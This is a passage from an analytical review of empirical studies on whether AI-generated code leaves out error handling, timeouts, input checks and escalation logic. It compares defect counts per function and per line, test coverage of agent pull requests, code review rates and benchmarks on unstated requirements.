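| Mao and colleagues | 19,816 AI and 36,467 human files in an earlier version of the paper | Comments crediting an AI tool | Alerts per thousand lines |
| Cotroneo and colleagues | 507,044 functions, each with one human and three AI versions | They generated two of the AI versions and took ChatGPT's from an existing dataset | Defects and flagged functions |
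| Improta and colleagues | 787,562 functions, with the same four versions | They generated it or took it from a set of known ChatGPT output | Defects and flagged functions |

### Did AI add checks or leave them out?

CodeRabbit found nearly twice as many error-handling problems in AI pull requests as in human ones, which it describes as missing null checks, early returns and exception logic. But Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?* reports the opposite, that AI pull requests were "almost twice as likely to check for errors".

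The sentence in the Stack Overflow article is almost certainly a slip in the wording. CodeRabbit sponsored and wrote the article, which describes the same data, and the sentence appears in a list of problems that the writers found alarming. The company counted faults, not the number of checks. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*, a separate account of the full report, also reports that error-handling gaps nearly doubled, and it lists missing error handling among the logic and correctness problems. The Stack Overflow article contains at least one other slip, since it calls the 470 pull requests 470 repositories.

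CodeRabbit flagged more missing or poor error handling per AI pull request than per human one. That doesn't necessarily mean the AI code was worse, because the pull requests may have differed in length.

### Longer changes and shorter functions

Suppose the average human pull request changes 100 lines. Its 6.45 issues then come to 64.5 per thousand lines. The rate for AI depends on how long its pull requests are:

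| Average pull request | Issues per pull request | Issues per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|
| Human, 100 lines | 6.45 | 64.5 |
| AI, 80 lines | 10.83 | 135.4 |
| AI, 100 lines | 10.83 | 108.3 |
| AI, 168 lines | 10.83 | 64.5 |
| AI, 250 lines | 10.83 | 43.3 |

AI pull requests average 10.83 issues and human ones 6.45, so both have the same number of issues per line if the AI pull requests are 1.68 times as long. If they are longer than that, AI code has fewer issues per line, even though it has more per pull request. For error-handling problems, the rates per line are equal if the AI pull requests are nearly twice as long.

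CodeRabbit's post doesn't give the lengths of the pull requests it compared. CodeRabbit warns on Stack Overflow that agents make very large changes easy, which suggests the AI pull requests were longer. The tenth of them with the most issues had 26 or more each, which is consistent with some being very large. But Mao and colleagues found that AI-assisted commits were smaller than human ones. If the same was true in CodeRabbit's sample, the gap in issues per line would be wider than the headline figure.

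The functions collected by Cotroneo and colleagues show the same effect with real numbers, but in the other direction, because the models' functions had roughly half as many lines as the human ones. The figures below are the published defect totals divided by the number of functions, and then by the average length that Improta and colleagues give. They are approximate because the lengths leave out functions that the software couldn't parse.

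| Defects | Python, per function | Python, per 1,000 lines | Java, per function | Java, per 1,000 lines | C, per function | C, per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.50 | 118 | 0.91 | 65 | 0.80 | 30 |
| OpenAI | 0.65 | 95 | 0.73 | 81 | 0.68 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.12 | 198 | 1.09 | 144 | 0.99 | 141 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 2.02 | 279 | 0.56 | 81 | 0.85 | 68 |

(The OpenAI model is GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023 for Python and Java, and gpt-oss-20B from 2025 for C. DeepSeek-Coder dates from 2023 and has 33 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Coder dates from 2024 and has 32 billion.)

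The AI code had fewer defects than the human code in five of the nine comparisons when counted by function, but in only one, GPT-3.5's Python, when counted by line. The code and the scanner were the same for both counts, so the choice of unit alone reversed four of the comparisons.

Counting defects per function is fairer here because every version is meant to do the same job, but a model that does less of the job can still score better. DeepSeek-Coder returned nothing for 19,612 of the Python tasks, about 7%, and a scanner finds no defects in an empty answer. Counting per line has a different flaw for missing error handling. Omitting a check makes the code shorter, while adding ten careful lines elsewhere lowers the defect rate without fixing anything. A better denominator would be the number of operations that can fail, but none of the four comparisons uses it.

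### Who wrote the code, and what for

Randomly mislabelling who wrote each file tends to make the difference between AI and human code look smaller than it is. In the earlier version of their paper, Mao and colleagues checked samples of files they had labelled as AI-generated. The label was right for 88 of 100 files chosen by fixed rules and 85 of 100 chosen by a language model. If 15% of the "AI" files were really typical human ones, the measured gap would be 85% of the true gap, in the same direction.

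CodeRabbit treated every pull request without signs of AI as human, and says it can't guarantee that this was correct. Suppose 30% of the 150 "human" pull requests had undisclosed AI help and averaged 10.83 issues each, the same as those labeled AI. The average for the purely human ones, h, would then satisfy 0.7h + 0.3 × 10.83 = 6.45, so h would be 4.57. AI pull requests would then average 2.4 times as many issues as human ones, instead of 1.7 times.

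Part of the gap could come from differences between the people and projects, which are harder to correct for. Developers who leave visible traces of AI may also take less care, or use agents for bigger jobs, and CodeRabbit's post doesn't describe any attempt to match projects or tasks.

Mao and colleagues matched each AI file with two human files in the same language from the same project, within 20% of its length where possible. The AI files were still longer on average, at 171 lines of code compared with 132 for the human files.

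The earlier version of the study found more alerts in the AI code, 12.81 per thousand lines against 11.58 in the human code. The revised version found fewer in the AI code. It took its human files from before the project began using AI, which makes it more likely that people wrote them but means the comparison is between code from different periods in a project's life. Since the result reversed between versions of the same study, neither pair of numbers is good evidence about AI code in general.

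People also edit generated code before they commit it. A developer may add a missing handler and leave the comment crediting ChatGPT in place, so Mao and colleagues measured the code people accepted rather than the model's original output. They found that AI-assisted commits needed more follow-up changes, possibly because some faults got past the first edit or because people were still building those parts of the project.

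Cotroneo and colleagues paired unedited model output with functions from popular GitHub projects, which people may have reviewed and corrected for years. Human editing therefore favors the human code in their comparison, whereas it favors the AI code in the other study. This difference could explain some of the disagreement between the two studies.

The models and the human authors also didn't have quite the same task. In Python and Java, a model received the function's first line and a description that averaged about 25 tokens, while the human author knew the rest of the project. Improta and colleagues suggest that the models' functions are shorter because they leave out error handling, edge cases and validation. This is plausible and agrees with the RobGen team's comparison with reference implementations, but Improta and colleagues didn't count those omissions. Some of the extra human code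 may deal with needs that weren't in the description.

AI functions aren't always shorter than human ones either. In the earlier version of the repository study, they averaged 8.2 statements, compared with 5.6 for human functions.

### Warnings that are not defects

All four comparisons count what an automated tool flagged, and much of that is unrelated to how code handles failures. In the earlier version of the repository study, the two most common weaknesses were values that the program stores but never uses and code that can never run. Together they made up 41% of the classified weaknesses in AI code and 48% in human code. A difference in total alerts can easily come from weaknesses like these.

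In the paired functions, the only per-line comparison that favored AI code depends on one Pylint rule. Pylint warned 202,259 times that human Python code used a class member whose name begins with an underscore, a convention for marking members that other code should not use. These warnings make up 47% of all the human Python defects, and Cotroneo and colleagues note that the practice is common in open-source projects and often intentional. Without this rule, the human rate falls from 118 to 62 defects per thousand lines, while GPT-3.5's falls only from 95 to 92, so the human code has the lower rate.

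CodeRabbit's severity ratings raise a similar doubt. According to Help Net Security, the company counted 240 critical issues per 100 human pull requests and 341 per 100 AI ones. That is more than two critical faults in the average human change to an open-source project, so the company's tool must either apply the label "critical" loosely or raise many false alarms. If the false alarm rate were the same for both groups, AI code would still have more critical issues, but the rate may be different for AI code, which also had over three times as many readability problems.

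Counts of error-handling warnings can also mislead, because code that doesn't try to handle an error can't trigger a warning for handling it badly. The five most common warnings for human-written Java included generic catches, with 9,749 cases. The top five for human-written Python included handlers that raised a new exception without linking it to the original, with 10,108 cases. Neither warning was in the top five for any of the models. The models may have handled errors better, or they may have written fewer handlers.

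The repository study's most relevant finding is that uncaught exceptions (CWE-248) and errors caught without any action (CWE-390) made up a larger share of the alerts in AI code than in human code. But in the revised version, AI code had fewer alerts in total, so a larger share could still be a smaller number. If AI and human code swallowed equally many exceptions per line, the share of alerts for swallowed exceptions would be 13.56 / 10.04 = 1.35 times as large in AI code. Only a higher ratio would mean that AI code swallows more exceptions per line. Code that wraps every network call in a try/except block also has more chances to swallow an exception than code that never catches any.

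### Differences that hold up

The paired functions are the best evidence because it is certain who wrote them and the functions in each set implement the same description. To compare languages, Cotroneo and colleagues sorted the warnings by the kind of fix needed, using Orthogonal Defect Classification. Its "checking" category covers faulty validation and error handling, including empty catch blocks, ignored return values and missing timeouts.

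In C, DeepSeek-Coder's code had 22,698 checking defects, while the human code and the other two models' code had between 4,360 and 7,583 each. Of DeepSeek-Coder's defects, 17,010 were calls whose return value the code never checked. Its functions were also about a quarter as long as the human ones, so its code was worse than the human code for this fault whether one counts by function or by line.

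The other two models came close to the human total by function but were worse by line. A reader who knows only that some C code is AI-generated therefore cannot tell whether to expect about as many unchecked results as in human code or several times more.

Python gives two results that point in opposite directions. Both come from Semgrep, a security scanner that the researchers ran on all the functions.

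| Findings in 285,249 Python functions | Human | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400) | 1,631 | 6,887 | 7,987 | 4,857 |
| Improper check for unusual conditions (CWE-754) | 13,157 | 1,539 | 528 | 8,214 |

Code from each of the three models had three to five times as many CWE-400 findings as code written by people. The models' functions were shorter, so the gap per line is even wider. Mistaken authorship can't explain the gap. It is less certain what the findings mean. Bandit classifies missing timeouts as CWE-400, but Semgrep has its own rules, and the class also covers other ways a program can use up memory or processing time. Neither paper reports the number of missing timeouts.

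Pylint has a rule for missing timeouts, and the researchers ran it. The warning was not among the five most common for GPT-3.5. The fifth most common appeared 7,108 times, so missing timeouts affected at most 2.5% of GPT-3.5's functions. By the same reasoning, they affected at most 3.5% of the human-written functions. These limits don't show whether GPT-3.5 or people omitted timeouts more often.

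The second row appears to show people doing much worse. Cotroneo and colleagues took it as confirmation that human projects often lack exception handling. But Improta and colleagues later found that Semgrep rated most of the human Python findings as merely informational, almost entirely because of this class. Qwen2.5-Coder also moves from fewer findings than people by function to slightly more by line. The row is good evidence that GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-Coder triggered this warning less often, and weak evidence that they dealt better with unusual conditions. (The 2025 paper's chart shows DeepSeek-Coder's 528 findings as zero, because they fell outside its ten most common classes.)

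These gaps may not apply to newer models. Improta and colleagues built a benchmark, CQBench, from 27,346 tasks on which at least two of the older models had each produced at least three findings. They gave 600 of these tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. Its code had 933 defects and the human code had 947, with a similar mix of types. In Python and Java its functions were nearly as long as the human ones, so it matters much less whether defects are counted in total or per line. In C its functions were about a fifth shorter, and they had slightly fewer defects in total (381, against 395 in the human code) but about 23% more per line.

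Opus 4.8 did worse than people on security. Semgrep flagged 30.2% of its answers and 22.7% of the human ones, with the clearest gap in Python. The excess came from race conditions, where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, and from faults such as letting a user's input run as a system command, not from missing error handlers or timeouts.

The tasks are unusually hard, and the model had one attempt at each, so the percentages don't describe everyday code. The human programmers also struggled with them, leaving at least one defect in 62% of their Python functions, 57.5% of their Java functions and 72% of their C functions.

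## Would tests or review reveal what is missing?

Ordinary tests would probably miss most of these omissions because they rarely simulate failures, and coverage reports measure only code that exists. A reviewer could notice a missing timeout or handler, but nobody appears to have counted how often reviewers of agent-written pull requests ask for one.

### What the tests ran

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,882 Java and Python pull requests by five coding agents, including Codex, Claude Code and Devin. Of the 4,387 that changed the program itself, only 49.6% also added or changed tests. The pull requests come from AIDev, a public collection first released in 2025, so the results may not hold for current agents.

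A pull request without new tests may still be well tested if the project's existing tests run the new code. The researchers therefore measured *test coverage*, the share of lines that run at least once during testing. They ran the full set of tests for 213 merged Java pull requests and 1,664 merged Python ones, all from projects they could build, and counted only the lines the agent had added:

coverage = lines run / (lines run + lines not run)

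If the agent had also changed the tests, they removed those changes and measured again. This showed how much the agent's own tests contributed.

Existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines agents added in Java but 27.0% in Python, and in 64.8% of the Python pull requests they ran none. Where agents had changed the tests, average coverage rose from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python, though in most of these pull requests it didn't rise. Of those without a gain, 42% in Java already had full coverage, while three quarters in Python contained new tests that didn't run any more of the agent's lines.

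Coverage of error handling was poor in both languages. The last row of this table adds up the published figures for every type of line:

| Type of added line | Java lines | Not run | Python lines | Not run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try/catch or try/except | 43 | 86.0% | 1,356 | 81.0% |
| Raising an exception | 80 | 67.5% | 536 | 82.3% |
| If | 308 | 13.3% | 3,094 | 62.5% |
| Assignment | 671 | 16.1% | 9,472 | 63.1% |
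| All types | 2,068 | about 28% | 29,368 | about 65% |

The 86% for Java represents 37 of 43 lines, so a handful of pull requests could change it a lot. The Python figure is more reliable, but it is less striking because the tests missed about 65% of all added lines. An exception handler does not run if no test causes the failure, or if no test calls the function at all, which must be common in Python. The study did not include human-written pull requests for comparison, and its Java projects were smaller than most in the collection.

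### Full coverage with nothing handled

An untested handler at least appears in the coverage report as a line that didn't run. A handler that the agent never wrote has no line to report. The test below replaces the network call with a stand-in that does nothing:

```python
def send_alert(message):
    requests.post(ONCALL_URL, json=message)
    return "paged"

def test_send_alert(monkeypatch):
    monkeypatch.setattr(requests, "post", lambda *args, **kwargs: None)
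    assert send_alert({"summary": "Gas leak reported"}) == "paged"
```

Both lines inside `send_alert` run, so its coverage is 100%, although it has no exception handling, timeout or retry. This version is safer:

```python
def send_alert(message):
    try:
        requests.post(ONCALL_URL, json=message, timeout=5)
    except requests.exceptions.RequestException:
        call_control_room(message)
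        return "control room called"
    return "paged"
```

The same test now runs three of the six lines, so coverage falls to 50%. A project that requires 80% coverage would accept the first version and reject the second until somebody wrote a test in which the call fails. Adding the timeout doesn't change coverage because it doesn't add a line.

The 81% and 86% miss rates have the same limitation. They are shares of the error-handling lines that agents wrote, so an agent that never wrote a handler would not raise either figure. Branch coverage is a stricter measure that checks whether tests have tried both outcomes of each `if`, but it doesn't reveal missing handlers either, because an exception that escapes a function isn't an outcome of any `if`.

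Coverage also doesn't show whether a test checked the result. If a function swallows the exception from a failed network call, a test that made the call fail would run the `pass` line, and the line would count as covered.

Tests rarely cause such failures even in mature software. In the Java applications that Stoica and colleagues searched for retry bugs, close to 10% of the unit tests (tests of one small part of a program) reached code that could retry, but they almost never triggered a retry. Only 0.1% to 0.5% of the tests injected a temporary error, and most of those checked little more than whether the program caught it.

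### Security repairs that passed their tests

Security research offers a close parallel. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, looked for "silent failures" in AI agents' attempts to make insecure Python code safe. They ran seven agent frameworks on 150 tasks and obtained 1,030 valid attempts. All seven frameworks used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. An attempt counted as a silent failure if it met four conditions:

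1. The code had no syntax errors.
2. It passed the available functional checks, including any tests for the task.
3. The scanner Bandit reported a serious weakness, or a scoring formula rated the code as likely to be exploitable.
4. A researcher read the code and confirmed the weakness.

The first three conditions left 252 attempts, and the researchers confirmed 170 of them as failures. In 82 of these, the agent had failed to make a necessary security change, including 42 where it kept a dangerous call and 22 where it left out an entire security control. The other 88 had a weak defence or a new vulnerability.

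One task was to repair code that built a system command from outside input. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables, but kept the unsafe call. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs. Silent failures pass their tests by definition, so the 170 cases show how tests can miss a weakness but don't measure how often this happens.

Some of the frameworks split the work among several roles, all played by the same model. In one case, the planner described a file-reading feature without saying that users must stay inside a safe folder. The engineer followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the code after checking it against the plan. Reviewers in the confirmed cases rarely flagged the weakness. But the sample included only final code that was still insecure, so it would exclude any weakness that a reviewer had caught and sent back for repair.

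Other models can do much better as reviewers. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test with planted defects in scientific code, such as wrong results and missing test files. Depending on the model, reviewers caught 31 to 46 of the 47 defects that reached review and wrongly rejected 0 to 40 of 69 sound changes. The three GPT models caught the most defects but also rejected the most sound changes. These results may not apply to missing timeouts or error handlers.

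Bai and colleagues study only security and explicitly exclude reliability, so their findings apply to it only by analogy. Tests with harmless inputs can't reveal a missing defence against attackers, just as tests against a server that always answers can't reveal a missing timeout.

### What human reviewers notice

Most agent-written pull requests get no human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 such pull requests in AIDev received no review, and that AI tools alone reviewed most of the rest. People took part in reviewing only 5,350 (16%), and some of their reviews contained only thanks or an instruction to an agent.

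Counts from Duma and colleagues imply that, in projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people reviewed about 30% of the agent-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. The low rate of review is therefore not necessarily a reaction to AI authorship.

Reviewers do sometimes ask for missing checks. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) describes a pull request in which a person pointed out that the code didn't handle null values. But two studies that sorted reviewers' comments on agents' code don't report how often this happens:

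- Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, used a language model to sort 19,007 comments into 12 themes. Just over 5% were about testing and validation, and 2.9% were about security, safety and reliability. No theme covers error handling, timeouts or retries, so a request for a timeout could be under reliability or under the largest theme, which covers features and functional correctness (38.5%).
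- Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, read 340 human comments on accepted pull requests. Functional faults, a group that includes missing validation, accounted for 24.9% of comments from the most active developers and 18.3% of those from other contributors. Requests for validation therefore made up at most a quarter of the comments.

The best sign that somebody corrects poor error handling comes from revisions to agent-written code. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 475 merged pull requests that developers had created with Claude Code between February and April 2025. Developers revised 214 of them before merging, and 102 of those revisions included bug fixes. The paper reports that the fixes typically improved the handling of critical errors, but it doesn't give a count. In one case, the agent's code only printed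 a warning when a file operation failed, and the revision made the program stop.

Even if all 102 included better error handling, they would make up only 21% of the merged pull requests. Claude also co-authored changes in 88 of the 214 revised pull requests, so human reviewers may not be responsible for all the revisions.

An older experiment tested whether reviewers can spot a missing check in human-written code. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to a Java program for managing staff holidays. In one version, the missing check allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which a user's text becomes part of a database command. In the other, the program accepted a negative number that would benefit the user.

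| Missing check | Reviewers | Found it at first | Found it after a warning | Never found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 | 13 | 15 |
| Negative number | 66 | 14 | 7 | 45 |

The warning was that the code contained a vulnerability of an unspecified kind. Of the 66 reviewers who missed the negative number, 37 found an ordinary bug planted in the same change, so they weren't all careless. Most of the missing checks discussed in earlier sections, such as null and range checks, are more like the negative-number flaw than a well-known attack.

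### Methods that can expose an omission

Fault injection, static rules and a written list of required behavior can all reveal omissions, but each has different blind spots. This table applies them to the landlord's program and the refund function:

| Defect | Fault injection | Static rule | Entry needed on a written list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing input check | If the tester also sends bad input | Only for known risky uses of the input | Reject a request with no address |
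| Missing exception handler | Yes | Sometimes, but a caller may handle the error | If paging fails, call the control room |
| Swallowed exception | If the test checks the outcome | Yes if the handler is empty, less reliably if it logs the error | If paging fails, call the control room |
| Missing timeout | Yes, with a server that never replies | Yes, for libraries the rule covers | Stop waiting after five seconds |
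| Missing or endless retries | Yes, with temporary and permanent faults | Rarely, because retry code has no standard form | Try each page three times |
| Unsafe second run | Yes, by stopping the program between writes | In simple cases | Never refund an order twice |
| Urgent case in the ordinary queue | No | No | Treat any smell of gas as an emergency |

Fault injection doesn't always require new tests. Stoica and colleagues exposed retry bugs by injecting faults while existing unit tests ran, and the crash tests on refund code worked similarly. But somebody still has to decide what the program should do when the fault occurs, because a test that only checks for crashes would pass a function that swallows the exception.

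A written list records that decision and gives reviewers something definite to look for. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* advises reviewers to check boundary values and look for missing validation of outside input. Its author also built a tool that runs a personal checklist on every change. This is advice rather than a measured result, and GitHub sells AI code review. The 2021 experiment suggests that the list's entries should be specific, because a general warning helped only 7 of the 52 reviewers who had missed the negative number.

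Static rules are the easiest to apply to every change, but they raise false alarms, partly because many can't follow code into other files. *AIRA* (2026) presents 15 checks for code that hides its failures, and lists reasoning across files as future work.

Neither fault injection nor a general static rule would reveal that the message "I can smell gas in the hall" goes into the ordinary queue, because every line of code works as written.

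## Has any study measured missing warnings or escalation?

No published study appears to count how often LLM-generated code leaves out escalation logic. Searches of the preprint server arXiv for work on escalation, urgent routing, on-call paging, alerting, human approval, alarms and crisis referral found none. The searches didn't use the words "triage" or "handoff" or include any medical database, so they could have missed a study.

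The closest evidence is a test of construction-safety scripts, which measured whether each script displayed a clear on-screen warning. Other studies count alerts and approval steps in automated workflows, or examine how models handle unstated requirements.

### Scripts for building sites

Uddin (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, tested how well chatbots write safety tools for construction staff who don't program. (Vibe coding means describing a program to an AI model in ordinary language and using the result with little or no checking of the code.) Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 150 requests, 50 for each of three personas:

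- The safety manager cites the rules of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, and supplies the necessary figures.
- The foreman is rushed and informal but gives most of the situation. One request is for "a quick app that tells me if this 15-foot trench needs a shield".
- The worker is vague and leaves out numbers that the calculation needs.

Three small commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024), GPT-4o-Mini (2024) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), each answered every request, producing 450 Python scripts in total. Uddin ran each script with a five-second limit, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged it on five yes-or-no questions.

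| Share of scripts | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o-Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran without crashing | 68.0% | 94.7% | 93.3% | 85.3% |
| Had error handling | 23.3% | 3.3% | 21.3% | 16.0% |
| Gave no clear safe-or-unsafe directive | 40.0% | 32.0% | 22.7% | 31.6% |
| Had wrong safety logic (of those that ran) | 35.3% | 56.3% | 41.4% | 45.3% |

Two software developers checked the judge by grading 90 of the scripts with the same questions. Agreement among the judge and the two developers was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This figure covers all five questions together, so agreement on any single question could be lower. The developers were not safety specialists, which matters most for the question about safety logic.

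Uddin's system prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request) partly explains the 16% figure for error handling. It banned scripts from asking the user for input and required the models to write any missing values into the code. A script that only multiplies numbers from its own text has little bad data to catch, so some of the missing handlers would have served no purpose.

More seriously, 174 of the 384 scripts that ran had wrong safety logic, such as calculating a scaffold's capacity with a safety factor of 2 when the rules require 4. Only 142 scripts in the whole study lacked a clear directive, so at least 32 of the 174 gave a clear verdict based on wrong logic. A clear "SAFE" from one of these could be worse than a bare number.

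### What the missing-directive figure captures

A script passed the directive test if it printed something like "UNSAFE: Do not proceed". It failed if it printed only a number, such as a maximum load, and left the user to work out whether the site was within the limit.

The 31.6% rate of missing directives covers all 450 scripts, including the 66 that crashed. All 210 scripts judged to have correct safety logic ran without crashing, so the judge evidently failed every crashed script on that question. If it also marked every crashed script as lacking a directive, then 76 of the 384 working scripts (19.8%) lacked one. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the worst model in the published table, would then have the lowest rate among working scripts, at 11.8%, compared with 17.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 28.2% for GPT-4o-Mini.

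A bare number is also sometimes the right answer. In one request, the safety manager asks for a calculator to work out the required spacing of a scaffold's ties, and "UNSAFE" would make little sense as an answer.

Even a perfect score on this test would say nothing about escalation. This script, which simplifies the US rule on trenches, would pass:

```python
def check_trench(depth_ft, shield_in_place):
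    if depth_ft >= 5 and not shield_in_place:
        print("UNSAFE: keep out of the trench")
    else:
        print("SAFE: proceed")

check_trench(depth_ft=15, shield_in_place=False)
```

Uddin's system prompt asked for an automated background service that runs without human intervention. Text printed by such a service usually goes into a log file, where only someone already checking the log would see it, so the workers beside the trench would not be warned. Printing the result would be enough if the foreman ran the code on a phone and read the output.

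A clear message and a message that reaches somebody are separate properties, and a script can have either one without the other:

| What the script does | Clear directive? | Escalation? |
|---|---|---|
| Prints "Depth: 15 feet" | No | No |
| Prints "UNSAFE: keep out of the trench" | Yes | No |
| Texts the supervisor "Depth: 15 feet, no shield" | Probably not | Yes |
| Texts the supervisor "UNSAFE: keep out of the trench" and phones the site manager if nobody replies | Yes | Yes |

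The 31.6% is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for missing escalation. The judge wasn't asked whether the scripts contacted anybody, so it's possible that none of the 450 did. That would usually be fine for a calculator that somebody runs by hand.

### Invented data and a reversed definition

Uddin also reports that models often invented missing safety data. The rate was 64.7% for the safety manager's requests, 82.0% for the foreman's and 87.3% for the worker's. In the paper's example, a user asks for a trench calculator without giving the soil type, and the model fills in "Type A", the most stable class of soil.

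The system prompt required the models to fill in realistic values for anything missing, so these rates mostly measure how often they followed that instruction. Uddin attributes the difference between personas to informal, stressed language, but Gemini had also written the worker's requests to leave out necessary numbers, which gave the models more values to fill in.

The paper also gives contradictory definitions of "true" on this question. In the main text, it means that the model invented data, but in the table of grading rules, it means that the script warned the user or stopped. If the judge followed the table, the published rates would be for scripts that behaved well. The table is probably wrong, because the models had instructions to fill the gaps. The human check couldn't settle which definition applies, because the developers used the same grading rules as the judge.

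A script that stops and reports that the soil type is missing lets a person decide what to do, which is closer to escalation than anything else the judge checked for. The study can't show how often models would do this if their instructions allowed it.

### Alerts and approvals in automated workflows

*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) comes closest to a direct count of escalation steps. It analysed 6,003 public workflows from n8n, a platform where users build automated workflows by connecting blocks called nodes. Each workflow uses a language model for some step, such as sorting emails. The paper doesn't establish whether people or models built the workflows, so its figures aren't rates for generated code.

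| Feature | Workflows | Share of 6,003 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the platform's error-handling settings | 1,829 | 30.5% |
| Error handling linked to the model's output | 684 | 11.4% |
| Error Trigger node | At most 100 | At most 1.7% |
| A person's approval before an outside action | 167 | 2.8% |

An Error Trigger node starts a workflow when another workflow fails, often to alert somebody. Tang and colleagues found 100 of these nodes, and much more often found settings that retry a step or let the workflow continue after an error. Workflows outside the 1.7% may still have alerts. One error workflow can serve many others, so its author might not include it in a published template, and an ordinary node can also send a message when a step fails. Public templates are also often examples or tutorials, which people may extend before relying on them.

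Two of the workflows show what the counts can miss. One checks a Gmail account every 15 minutes and has a model pick out high-priority messages. It labels each one and saves a draft reply, but an urgent message still waits until somebody opens the inbox. The other sends a model's draft to a person for approval by Slack or email, and escalates the request to a manager if nobody answers in time. An automatic count would record the approval step but not the more important escalation step.

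Research on model-written workflows has measured things other than missing warnings or escalation. *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (2025) scored generated workflows on their structure and their similarity to a reference. In a test set of 108, 17.3% of GPT-4o's workflows had obvious structural errors. One request was to find all incidents assigned to any user who becomes inactive and reassign them to that user's manager. That is a simple escalation rule, but the request states it explicitly, so following it doesn't show that a model would add the rule unprompted.

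Another related study, *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026), measured logging rather than warnings or escalation. It compared 4,550 pull requests by coding agents with 3,276 by people. Agents changed logging code less often than people in 58.4% of the projects, and they failed to follow 67% of requests to add or improve it. A log entry does not itself alert anyone, but many alerting tools watch logs, so a missing entry can also mean a missing alert.

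Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, come close to counting missing alerts. They audited 200 publicly deployed applications built with Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds web applications from conversation, and sorted the flaws using a standard list from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. They found logging failures, a category that also covers alerting in the 2025 list, in 28.5% of the applications. The paper gives no separate figure for alerts and counts only flaws that an attacker could exploit. The alerts in this category are also meant for notifying an operator of an attack rather than a landlord's staff of a gas leak.

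### Requirements that nobody stated

Several studies from 2026 looked at requirements that users leave out of their requests, but none set out to test escalation. A user might, for example, ask a model for a repair-reporting service without saying what it should do about a gas leak reported at night.

*Context Before Code* (Shuvo, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes building two systems by prompting a language model. One lets project teams train a shared AI assistant, and the other answers questions from academic documents. The generated code usually lacked background processing, checks on users' roles and rules to keep projects apart unless the developers specified them. For example, early code didn't filter database queries by project, so one team could have read another's data. The paper is one small team's account of its own work, based on its commits, prompts and notes, and it doesn't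 count the omissions.

Both systems send some cases to a person. When sources conflict, the assistant opens a ticket and stops updating its memory until an administrator resolves the ticket. The document tool queues low-confidence answers for review. The developers had listed both features as requirements, so these systems don't show whether a model would have added them by itself. Neither feature deals with urgency, and the queue is useful only if an administrator checks it.

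Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCheck*, counted failures in a more controlled setting. They had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable each build four applications: a speaker scheduler, a task board, a shop and an image gallery. Each application went through four scripted stages, from the first version to later changes, and the researchers compared the code with expectations they had written beforehand. They found 23 distinct failures, in five groups:

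- The screen showed something that didn't match the data. Clicking a picture in the gallery opened a different one.
- A later change removed an earlier rule. All three systems forgot that a speaker could have only one slot.
- A feature that the screen advertised didn't work. Two task boards invited users to drag cards to an archive, but dropping a card there did nothing.
- A change broke something that had worked. Cards stopped showing their status.
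- The application didn't save data properly. Lovable's scheduler lost its speaker list when the page reloaded.

None of the paper's examples concerns urgency or notifying a person, and none of the four applications has much need for either. Some of the failures would be dangerous in a program that needed them. In another example, a shop displays "Discount applied!" without saving or showing the new total. The same fault in the landlord's program would show a tenant a message that help was coming when nobody had been paged. A programmer could also state an escalation rule at the start and lose it in a later edit, as happened with the speaker rule.

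Vir and colleagues' tool could check part of this. A user can specify that clicking a button must always call a particular outside service, and the tool then searches the code for any path that skips the call. It found all 30 faults that the researchers planted in four other applications, while the best language model found 26. But the tool can only check rules that somebody has thought to specify.

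### Do agents ask about what is missing?

A model could also learn an unstated rule by asking. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Each agent received an incomplete request, questioned a simulated client, and then wrote the software without further help. A task counted as passed only if the software passed every acceptance test.

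The researchers tried three conditions with two of the models:

| Tasks passed | No questions | Questions before coding | Full requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions helped a great deal, but the agents stopped asking too early. Across the nine models in the main test, the average share of hidden requirements that clients had fully disclosed by then ranged from only 34% to 54%. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, still failed 33 of the 100 tasks.

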